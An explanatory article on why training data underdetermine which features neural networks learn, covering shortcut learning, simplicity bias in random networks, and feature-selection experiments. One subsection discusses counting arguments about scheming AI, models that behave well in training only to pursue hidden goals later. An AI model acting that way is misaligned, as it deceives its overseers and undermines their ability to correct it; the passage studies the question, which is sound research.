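# Simplicity bias and underdetermination: why training data alone does not fix which features a neural network learns

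## What training data can and cannot settle

Underdetermination occurs when several different rules fit the available data equally well. It arises whenever a neural network learns from examples, because the examples rule out many possible rules but still leave many that fit. Which of these the network learns depends on the training procedure, the network's architecture and any earlier training. These usually favour rules based on simple or easily extracted properties of the input, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. The choice of rule matters in practice because two rules can agree on every training example and disagree on later inputs.

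### Networks, training and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". In between, it multiplies, adds and applies simple nonlinear steps. The network's architecture fixes which steps feed into which. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large network has billions of them, and changing them changes the function.

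To train a network, the designer collects inputs paired with the right answers (the labels) and chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The weights start at random values. Gradient descent then computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on small random batches of examples. A single number, the random seed, fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

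Modern networks are flexible enough to push the training loss close to zero on almost any data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones. Popular networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, though the labels had no pattern to learn, and failed on new images. The same networks did well on both when trained with the true labels. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore poor evidence that a network has found a rule that works on new data.

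Designers shuffle the data, train the network on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest, called the held-out test set. Both parts come from the same source, so the result is an in-distribution score. Accuracy can be quite different on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

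### Counting the rules that fit

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, work with a problem small enough to count every possible rule. The input is seven yes/no answers, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possible cases. A rule assigns yes or no to each case, so there are $2^{128}$ rules, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If 64 of the cases are labelled, the other 64 can still be either yes or no, which leaves $2^{64}$ rules, about $2 \times 10^{19}$, that fit every label.

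Each further yes-or-no label halves the number of rules that fit the data, but on any unlabelled case, exactly half of the remaining rules give "yes" and half give "no", however many labels have come in. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ labelled inputs, $k^{n-m}$ rules fit. Fixing the label of one further input leaves $n-m-1$ inputs free, so for each of the $k$ labels, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these rules assign it to that input. A learner that picked at random among the fitting rules would do no better than chance on the unseen cases.

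This feels wrong because in most real problems one continuation looks much more natural than the others. An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows where that feeling comes from. It uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round after 18 like the hours on a clock. The data show that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. The rule $f(x) = x$ fits these data and sends 0 to 0. The rule $f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ also fits, since the product is zero at all three observed points, but it sends 0 to 9.

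Family size does not separate the cubic rule from $f(x) = x$. The cubic rule belongs to a larger and more flexible family, which might seem to make it more prone to overfitting. But it also belongs to a family of 361 rules (fix the cubic and quadratic terms and let the others vary), the same as the number of straight-line rules. Someone who favours $f(x) = x$ had that preference before seeing the data.

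### Birds and their backgrounds

In practice, the competing rules usually rely on different features that happen to occur together, and are rarely arbitrary tables of answers. A feature is a property computed from the input that a model can use to predict the label. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a collection of images in which the task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how the images were made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of oceans and lakes, or of bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the usual training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, while in the test set half do. *AIM* (2025) describes a stricter version in which bird and background match in every training image.

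In the strict version, a network can classify every training image correctly using either the bird or the scenery. The bird is the core feature, the one the designer wants the network to use. The scenery is a shortcut feature, which is correlated with the right answer and easier to use, but useless once the correlation breaks. The training data therefore don't settle how the network will classify a duck in a bamboo forest, where the bird and the scenery indicate different labels.

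In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) took an image network already trained on other photographs and trained it to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using only images in which the bird matched its background (3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water). The network reached 68.4% accuracy on the test set and 33.4% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A rule that used only the bird would score 100% on both measures, while one that used only the background would score 50% and 0%, because bird and background mismatch in half the test images. The network's scores fall in between, so it learned something about birds, but in the worst group it gave the answer that matched the background about two times in three.

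Roder and Schweighofer also trained on the usual set, which adds 240 mismatched images. Accuracy rose to 93.6% overall and 74.9% in the worst group. Each of those 240 is a disambiguating example, a training example on which two candidate features disagree, so that its label favours one of them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that very little such evidence can be enough in principle. If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, a single labelled cow in the desert settles whether the labels follow the animal or the ground. This holds for someone who already knows both rules and only has to choose between them. The errors that remained with 240 mismatched images indicate that ordinary training uses such examples less efficiently.

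### Why the held-out test does not help

If a designer split the perfectly matched bird images into a training set and a test set, the scenery rule would get an excellent test score. A larger test set would not change this, because a test can distinguish two rules only with inputs on which they disagree, such as a duck in a forest, and the source of the images never produces one.

Lee and colleagues state this generally. Any two rules whose error on the training source is below some small threshold must give nearly the same answers on that source, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. If each errs on at most 1% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 2%. Held-out examples from that source therefore give almost no reason to prefer one such rule over another. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also cautions that test error only estimates the true error on the source,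 and that treating the two as the same can obscure the effects of a change of source.

The held-out test is useful for catching rules that merely memorised the training examples, but many different rules can still pass it. In the seven-input problem, suppose 32 of the 64 unlabelled cases serve as a test set. Then $2^{32}$ rules, more than four billion, fit the training data and pass the test, and they still split evenly on each of the remaining 32 cases.

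Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. At least three rules solve it: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position, since stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. All three pass a held-out test. A plain network, in which every pixel has its own weights, learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers varied the positions. They note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would prevent it from using position, so it would learn a different rule even with the same data and held-out test. Varying the positions is a stress test, an evaluation designed to show which of several equally well-fitting rules a model learned.

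### The need for an inductive bias

If neither the training data nor the held-out test picks out one rule, the choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. The no-free-lunch theorems, proved by Wolpert and Schaffer in the 1990s, apply the counting argument to learners. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose someone has tasted six of them. Each of the other two can have either of two labels, so four rules fit the six tasted kinds. Whatever a learner guesses about the other two, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four rules, a sensible learner and a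 perverse one both get half their guesses right.

Wolpert took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, because the average gives every possible rule the same weight. Under that assumption, observed cases carry no information about the next one, so it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They conclude only that any procedure that takes in data alone and returns a rule must contain an inductive bias. Past experience cannot be the ultimate source of that bias. Ebtekar and colleagues show that generalizing from earlier problems to the next one is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies.

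Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems do not resemble a uniform draw from all possible problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given output. For almost every randomly chosen labelling, that program is about as long as the labelling itself. Labels in real datasets are much more compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues showed by compressing them with trained networks. They also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delay records, into images and found that networks designed for photographs still generalised well on them. They conclude that real data and neural networks, even those with random weights, share a bias towards low complexity, so a single kind of learner can succeed on many problems.

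That answers the pessimistic reading of the theorems well, but it helps less with the duck in the forest. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish problems on which a learner generalises poorly from out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails. A general preference for simple rules need not lead a model to classify by the bird, since "water in the picture" may well be the simpler rule.

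Sterkenburg and colleagues also object to the idea that simplicity explains good generalisation. The length of a description depends on the language, and a suitable change of language can make a long rule short. They also know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule to its accuracy on new data, like those that exist for restricted families of rules. If they are right, "simple rules generalise well" is a substantive assumption about the data at hand. The compression results support this assumption for the datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tried, but do not establish it as a general principle.

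### Structural conflict and underspecified pipelines

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons a network can end up with a shortcut. One is structural conflict, in which the shortcut improves the in-distribution score. The paper's example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. A doctor who draws such a mark may know things that the photograph does not show. A network that uses the ink therefore scores higher on data from the same source than any network that ignores it, and a more thorough search for the best score would lead to the ink more reliably. But the marks will be missing when the network is used to help make the diagnosis.

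An underspecified pipeline may not select the desired rule, even though that rule scores as well as its rivals. A pipeline is the whole procedure that produces a model, including the data, architecture, optimiser and validation. It is underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with too few equations. Given only $x + y = 10$, a solver that starts from a guess and improves it will return a pair of numbers that depends on the starting guess. The perfectly matched birds are a case of this kind, at least if the picture of the bird is enough to identify it, because a network can then ignore the scenery without losing accuracy.

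Under a structural conflict, identically trained models should share the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, models that differ only in random seed can behave differently under a stress test, as D'Amour and colleagues found in vision, language and medical applications. Removing the ink shortcut lowers the in-distribution score, whereas adding a constraint that selects the desired rule in an underspecified pipeline need not.

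In the usual Waterbirds training set, the scenery rule is right 95% of the time and the bird rule is always right. The data therefore favour the bird rule, but the trained network still depends partly on scenery, so this set fits neither description neatly.

Someone also has to decide which rule is the desired one. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, observe that shape should matter more than background when recognising birds, but colour might sensibly matter more than shape for traffic signs. They use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model would need to perform as desired.

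### Logic, preference and prediction

Discussions of this subject often conflate claims that need different kinds of support. One of them, that many rules fit the same data, is a matter of logic. It follows from counting, so no experiment could overturn it.

The claim that training prefers some of the fitting rules to others is empirical, because the number of fitting rules is also compatible with choosing among them at random. Real networks evidently don't choose at random, since they score far better than chance on held-out data. But this shows only that some preference exists. Experiments must determine whether it favours simple rules, in which sense of "simple", and whether it comes from the architecture or from gradient descent.

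Whether anyone can predict the preference in advance is a further empirical question, and two findings that seem to conflict on it concern different things. Mingard and colleagues report accurately predicting how probable different functions are across many training runs on the seven-input problem, which has 128 possible inputs. D'Amour and colleagues compared individual finished models, trained on photographs, text and patient records, and concluded that choices made for convenience, such as how to set the starting weights, can determine a model's real-world behaviour "in unpredictable ways". Someone could know the odds over a thousand runs and still not know which rule a particular run has produced.

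## Which functions random networks compute

A network with random weights computes some function even before training. If random weights produce some functions far more often than others, the architecture is biased toward those functions, and this bias may carry over to trained networks. Researchers have measured the bias on problems small enough to identify every function, but they still disagree about how much of a trained network's behaviour it explains.

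### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function. If someone draws the weights at random from a fixed distribution, the probability $P(f)$ of getting the function $f$ is the share of weight space that the map sends to $f$. Researchers often call this share the volume of $f$.

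A single artificial neuron is simple enough to analyse by hand. A neuron with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and three weights, $x$, $y$ and $z$, outputs 1 if $xa + yb + z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In a comment on the essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a reader called drocta calculated how much of the weight space some functions take up when the weights are spread evenly over a cube centred on zero. The function that always outputs 1 takes up 13/48 of the cube, "a or b" takes up 2/48 and "a and b" takes up 1/48. Reversing the sign of every weight swaps the two outputs, so the function that always outputs 0 also takes up 13/48. More than half of these random neurons therefore give the same output for every input. If the 16 possible functions of two inputs were equally likely, each would take up 3/48.

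Volume does not follow simplicity exactly, even here. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns "a and b" into "a or b", so it is hard to call either function simpler, yet one has twice the volume of the other.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, did the same for the seven-input problem and its $2^{128}$ possible functions. Their network had about 2,000 weights and two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 40 units each. The units were ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and output zero otherwise. For each random draw of the weights, they recorded the network's answers to all 128 inputs as a string of zeros and ones, then counted how often each string came up. Their largest sample had $10^{10}$ draws.

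If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank $r$ closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and the curve hardly changed when the weights were drawn from other distributions. The estimated probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, because a sample of ten billion cannot measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

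They also checked that this network can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions, so the rare functions are rare because few weight settings produce them, not because the network is too small to express them.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity

To find out whether the common functions were simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues needed a number for simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, would be the natural choice, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They used Lempel-Ziv complexity instead, which comes from a method of file compression. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything that came earlier. A repetitive string yields a few long words and an irregular one yields many short words. For a string $x$ of length $n$,

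$$K(x) = \log_2 n \times \frac{N(x) + N(x\text{ reversed})}{2},$$

where $N$ is the number of words. Constant strings get the value $\log_2 n$ by definition. With $n = 128$, $\log_2 n$ is 7, so a constant function has complexity 7. The alternating string 0101… splits into 0, then 1, then one long word that repeats what came before. That makes three words in either direction and a complexity of 21.

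In a sample of $10^8$ draws, every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The probabilities stayed below a bound of the form

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

in which $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, each additional word in the string lowers the bound by a factor of $2^7 = 128$.

The measure is partly arbitrary because it depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several alternatives, including the length of the shortest logical formula they could find and the share of inputs for which flipping one bit changes the answer. Probability also fell with complexity on these measures, but the measures do not always agree. A function that outputs 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1 can be computed by a very short program, yet flipping any bit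 always changes its answer, so it is as complex as possible on the bit-flipping measure. In the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, one reader called it misleading to describe such results in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Chris Mingard, who has worked on several of these studies, agreed that it was not the best measure.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, write that a broadly applicable measure of simplicity "remains elusive". They propose one based on the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate a network's output along straight lines between data points. In their tests, it tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than several older measures.

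### Why common functions must be simple

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. Someone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could, in principle, list all the functions with their probabilities and give each one a binary code, with shorter codes for more common functions. By a standard result, a function of probability $P(f)$ needs a code of only about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits, so a function that comes up once in a thousand draws needs about ten bits. This code, together with a description of the architecture and weight distribution, fully describes the function. If that description is short, a common function must therefore have a short description too.

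The argument shows that complex functions cannot be common, but a simple function may still be rare. It also doesn't prove that any functions are common. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their samples to show that the bias exists.

They also looked for simplicity bias in a larger network, a four-layer convolutional one, by estimating the probability of the labels it gave to 1,000 small photographs. More probable labellings were again simpler, according to a version of the bit-flipping measure adapted to images.

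### When the bias is too weak

These results did not show whether the bias towards simple functions is what makes trained networks generalise. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether performance also changes. ReLU networks are unsuitable for such a test because their bias barely depends on the scale of the random weights. Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Their network had ten layers of 40 units, and they varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8.

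With small weights, a deep tanh network is in an ordered regime, where two similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. With large weights, it is in a chaotic regime, where the layers make similar inputs less alike, so a small change to the input can easily flip the output. Mingard and colleagues drew $10^8$ random networks at each weight scale and found that the bias towards simple functions weakened as the weights grew.

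They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. When the target was simple, networks that started at scale 1 made far fewer errors than networks that started at scale 8. Both did poorly when the target was very complex. The scale-1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the scale-8 networks typically learned one more complex than the target.

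The scale-8 networks are still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function. But the average probability is only $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so even one of the simplest functions comes up only about once in $3 \times 10^{13}$ draws.

The preference fails because there are so many complex functions. The number of strings with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Suppose the probability of each individual function falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$. The probability of getting some function of complexity $K$ is then proportional to

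$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

If $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is close to what happens in the scale-1 network. If $\alpha = 0.9$, a complexity of 110 is about a thousand ($2^{10}$) times more likely than a complexity of 10. Each simple function is still much more likely than each complex one, but a randomly drawn function will nearly always be complex. The claim that "networks prefer simple functions" can therefore be true of every pair of functions and still be misleading about what a typical network computes.

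One anonymous referee, in the paper's *Peer Review File*, called the set-up "extremely unrealistic" and said that nobody uses such a network in practice. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists study magnetism with similarly simplified models, and that their network can express every one of the $2^{128}$ functions and can easily overfit, which is the behaviour they wanted to explain. They also showed that larger weights worsen generalisation on handwritten digits and small photographs. The reply is convincing about why networks generalise at all, but the seven-input problem is less informative about birds and backgrounds, because its inputs are seven interchangeable switches, whereas a photograph contains some features much easier to extract than others.

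### From prior to posterior

Training data rule out functions. If one draws random weights and keeps only the networks that fit every training label, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each remaining function. Write $S$ for the training data. The prior is $P(f)$, the probability before any data. The likelihood $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ fits all the labels and 0 if it does not. The posterior is therefore

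$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The data remove some functions and scale up the rest by the same factor, so the relative odds of any two surviving functions stay exactly as they were before training.

For the neuron with two inputs, suppose the output in the training data is 1 when both inputs are 0 and also when both are 1. Four functions fit these data. The same kind of volume calculation gives their priors, which add up to 17/48.

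| Function | Output for $a=1$, $b=0$ | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 13/48 | 13/17 |
| "If b then a" | 1 | 2/48 | 2/17 |
| "If a then b" | 0 | 2/48 | 2/17 |
| "a equals b" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the unseen input $a = 1$, $b = 0$, two of the fitting functions output 1 and two output 0, as the counting argument in the previous section implies. Weighting the functions by volume raises the probability of the answer 1 from 1/2 to 15/17, or 88%. This increase comes entirely from the prior, since the data are the same.

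Mingard and colleagues also worked out how the amount of data affects the result. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. Averaged over training sets, its posterior is therefore roughly proportional to $P(f)(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits them all about once in 850 times, so it would need a prior about 850 times the correct function's to be as likely after training. These predictions, grouped by complexity, matched actual training results well for simple and complex targets and for different amounts of data.

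A shortcut that never fails on the training source has $\epsilon = 0$ there, so more data from that source do not lower its odds against the rule the designer wants. On this account, if bird and background always match, the ratio of the two rules' priors fixes those odds before training starts.

### Weight-space volume or the optimiser's path

All of this assumes that training finds each function about as often as random sampling would. Gradient descent instead starts at one point and moves downhill, so it might favour functions that occupy little volume in parameter space but are easy to reach.

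Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared training with random sampling of weights in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual batch-by-batch training method. For each combination of network and dataset, they typically trained between $10^4$ and $10^6$ networks and counted how often each labelling of the test set came up. They also estimated how often random weights would produce the same labelling, given that they fit the training data. The probabilities agreed closely for several types of network, on handwritten digits, clothing images, film reviews and radar data. This is strong evidence that the volume of weight space a function occupies affects whether training finds it, because the estimated probabilities of functions that fit the training data vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the tiny fraction with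 the highest probabilities.

They could not sample the random networks directly, since almost none would fit the training data, so they used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser and its settings. In earlier work, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to choose a spread for the random weights, and the spread they measured in trained networks was about ten times smaller than the one they had chosen. They took this as a possible sign that gradient descent finds better solutions than random sampling does.

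In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fitted networks to training data without gradient descent. Their "guess-and-check" method draws random weights until the network labels every training example correctly. With few training examples, the resulting networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that do not. Researchers now call this the volume hypothesis.

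Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the match to an unusual choice of starting weights. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell the digit 0 from 7 using 16 images. With starting weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check did not improve.

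The scale of the weights affects gradient descent but not guess-and-check, because doubling the weights in one layer of these ReLU networks doubles the final scores without changing which score is higher. Large weights give large scores, so in gradient descent the loss is close to zero as soon as the labels are right, the gradients almost vanish and learning stops. With smaller weights, gradient descent continues and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training examples. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions it then finds generalise better and occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

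Peleg and Hein found that making the layers wider improved gradient descent but left guess-and-check mostly unaffected, so they attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Adding layers harmed both about equally, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified setting that guess-and-check gets worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. Their result on depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found, which suggests that the effect of depth depends on details of the set-up.

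Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny training sets. Random guesses at 16 yes-or-no labels are all correct about once in 65,000 attempts, and at 32 labels about once in four billion. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead uses a method from statistical physics. It restricts every weight to +1 or −1 and takes a random walk through weight space, steering away from combinations of training and test accuracy that the walk has already visited often. The amount of steering needed at each combination gives an estimate of its volume. The paper uses this method to study ten-way image classification with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

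This helps reconcile the earlier results, because Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while a study that Pakman and colleagues cite in favour of the volume hypothesis used much more data. On the present evidence, the optimiser matters most when examples are scarce, and the architecture explains more of the result as the number of examples grows. But even 600 examples is few, and no one has made the same measurement on a large modern network. Mingard and colleagues themselves suggest that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

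Pakman and colleagues also point out that how well a network generalises depends on the test data, so the training set alone does not determine it. The experiments on both sides of this dispute drew their test data from the same source as the training data, so a large volume of solutions with good test accuracy could consist entirely of networks that rely on the background.

### Architectures with a different bias

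In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney, Armand Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined how the bias depends on architecture, again using networks with random weights. They measured complexity in several ways, including how rapidly the output varies as the input changes. Networks with ReLU units computed simple functions across a wide range of weight scales and depths. With other activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit), such as sine waves, the functions became much more complex when the weights were larger or the network had more layers. Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias is not inherent in neural networks but depends on components such as ReLUs, layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) and residual connections (which let a signal skip a layer). By choosing other components, a designer can build a network that favours almost any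 level of complexity.

The tanh experiment is consistent with this. Large weights push tanh units to the flat ends of their curve, where they act like switches, and ten layers of switches can turn a small change in the input into a different answer. ReLUs don't flatten out for large inputs, so larger weights mostly enlarge the output.

In a later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Liangze Jiang and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to design an activation function for each task, to find which bias works best. For image classification, the best functions were almost the same as the standard ones. For tabular data, some regression problems and some tasks with shortcut features, the best functions biased networks towards more complex solutions and performed better than the standard ones. The usual simplicity bias is therefore partly a result of design choices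 that suited the problems people cared about, and a designer who doesn't want a network to rely on an easy shortcut can change the bias to some extent.

### Counting arguments about scheming

A dispute about whether training will produce scheming AI also depends on how to weigh the functions that fit the training data. A scheming model behaves well during training because it has worked out that doing so will help it gain power later, for the sake of some goal its designers did not intend. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a counting argument for expecting such models. On this argument, a model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to perform well during training. More of the possible models that score well are therefore schemers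 than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith relies on what he calls a hazy version of the counting argument rather than a strict count. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their own situation and were trained with ordinary methods.

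Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that training nearly always produces overfitting. A network that generalises must give specific answers on new inputs, while one that overfits can give almost any answers, so vastly more functions overfit than generalise. Because trained networks often do generalise, Belrose and Pope conclude that counting functions in this way gives no evidence about what training will produce.

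The objection succeeds against the strict version. A learner that gave equal weight to all functions that fit the training data would perform at chance on new data, and real networks do much better. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or weight settings, not functions. That count gives complex functions much less weight, so it no longer predicts overfitting, but it might still favour schemers.

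The formula for the weak bias shows that such a count would also need to include how much more complex the unintended goals are than the intended one. Suppose that each goal's prior falls as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity, and that about a million ($2^{20}$) unintended goals would produce equally good behaviour in training. If each is 30 bits more complex than the intended goal, their combined weight is $2^{20} \times 2^{-30}$, or about a thousandth of the intended goal's. If each is only 10 bits more complex, together they outweigh it by about a thousand to one. The conclusion also depends on whether the prior has this form.

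The success of ordinary generalisation does not show whether a bias towards simplicity would rule out unintended goals. Most overfitting functions are complex because they must specify arbitrary answers for many separate inputs. An unintended goal could instead be short and systematic, like "classify by the scenery", and a simplicity bias would then do little to rule it out or might even favour it. However, a scheming model must also be able to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, which may add complexity. Nobody has measured the volume that different goals occupy in the weight space of a large model, and the experiments on random networks concern yes-or-no functions and image labels, where there are no goals to compare.

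## Networks given one simple and many complex features

Testing which feature a network picks when some are simpler than others requires data in which several features each predict the label and differ in complexity by a known amount. The seven-input problem does not meet this requirement. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets that do, and found that trained networks used the simplest feature and ignored the others. Later studies explain part of this result, and also qualify it by showing that networks retain some information about the ignored features.

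### Counting the pieces of a boundary

Most of the datasets are artificial. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a feature. One feature is linear. It lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features. The values of a 5-slab feature fall into five separate bands that alternate between the two classes, so a classifier that uses only this feature needs four thresholds. A 7-slab feature needs six.

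Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature by the decision boundary it requires, which is the surface where a classifier's answer changes. A feature is simpler if its boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, a 5-slab needs four, and a 7-slab needs six. One dataset combines a linear feature with 49 5-slabs, and another combines a 5-slab with 49 7-slabs. In both, any single feature is enough to label every example correctly. The researchers randomly rotated the data before training so that no single input corresponded to a single feature.

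They made an image version from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each image has a digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. Images in one class always pair a 0 with a car, and images in the other always pair a 1 with a truck. The vehicle half is a good feature by itself. GoogLeNet, a well-known convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the cars from the trucks. The digit stands in for the linear feature by analogy, since nobody counted the boundary pieces for either half. The digit may also be more available, meaning that a network can extract it more easily for reasons other than simplicity.

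### Shuffling one feature at a time

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffle a feature's values across the test examples. When they shuffle the linear feature, each example keeps its label and other features but gets its linear value from a random example, so that value no longer carries information about the label. If accuracy drops to chance, the network relied entirely on the linear feature. They then shuffle all the slabs and leave the linear feature unchanged. They also compare the network's raw scores before and after shuffling, because a feature can affect the network's confidence without changing its answers.

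The experiments used a ranking measure that equals 1.0 when the network scores every positive example above every negative one, and 0.5 when the ranking is random. For fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on both artificial datasets, shuffling the simplest feature lowered the measure to about 0.5, while shuffling all 49 complex features left it at 1.0. Shuffling the complex features also barely changed the raw scores of the fully connected networks, so these networks stayed just as confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one. Even with 249 complex features and one simple feature, a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on the simple one alone.

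The networks could learn the slabs. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy.

On the digit and vehicle images, four standard image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 with the digits shuffled and 1.00 with the vehicles shuffled. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave similar results. On the artificial data, networks still relied on the simple feature with different optimisers and activation functions, with two common forms of regularisation (penalties or random disruptions meant to reduce overfitting), and with starting weights up to ten times larger or smaller than usual.

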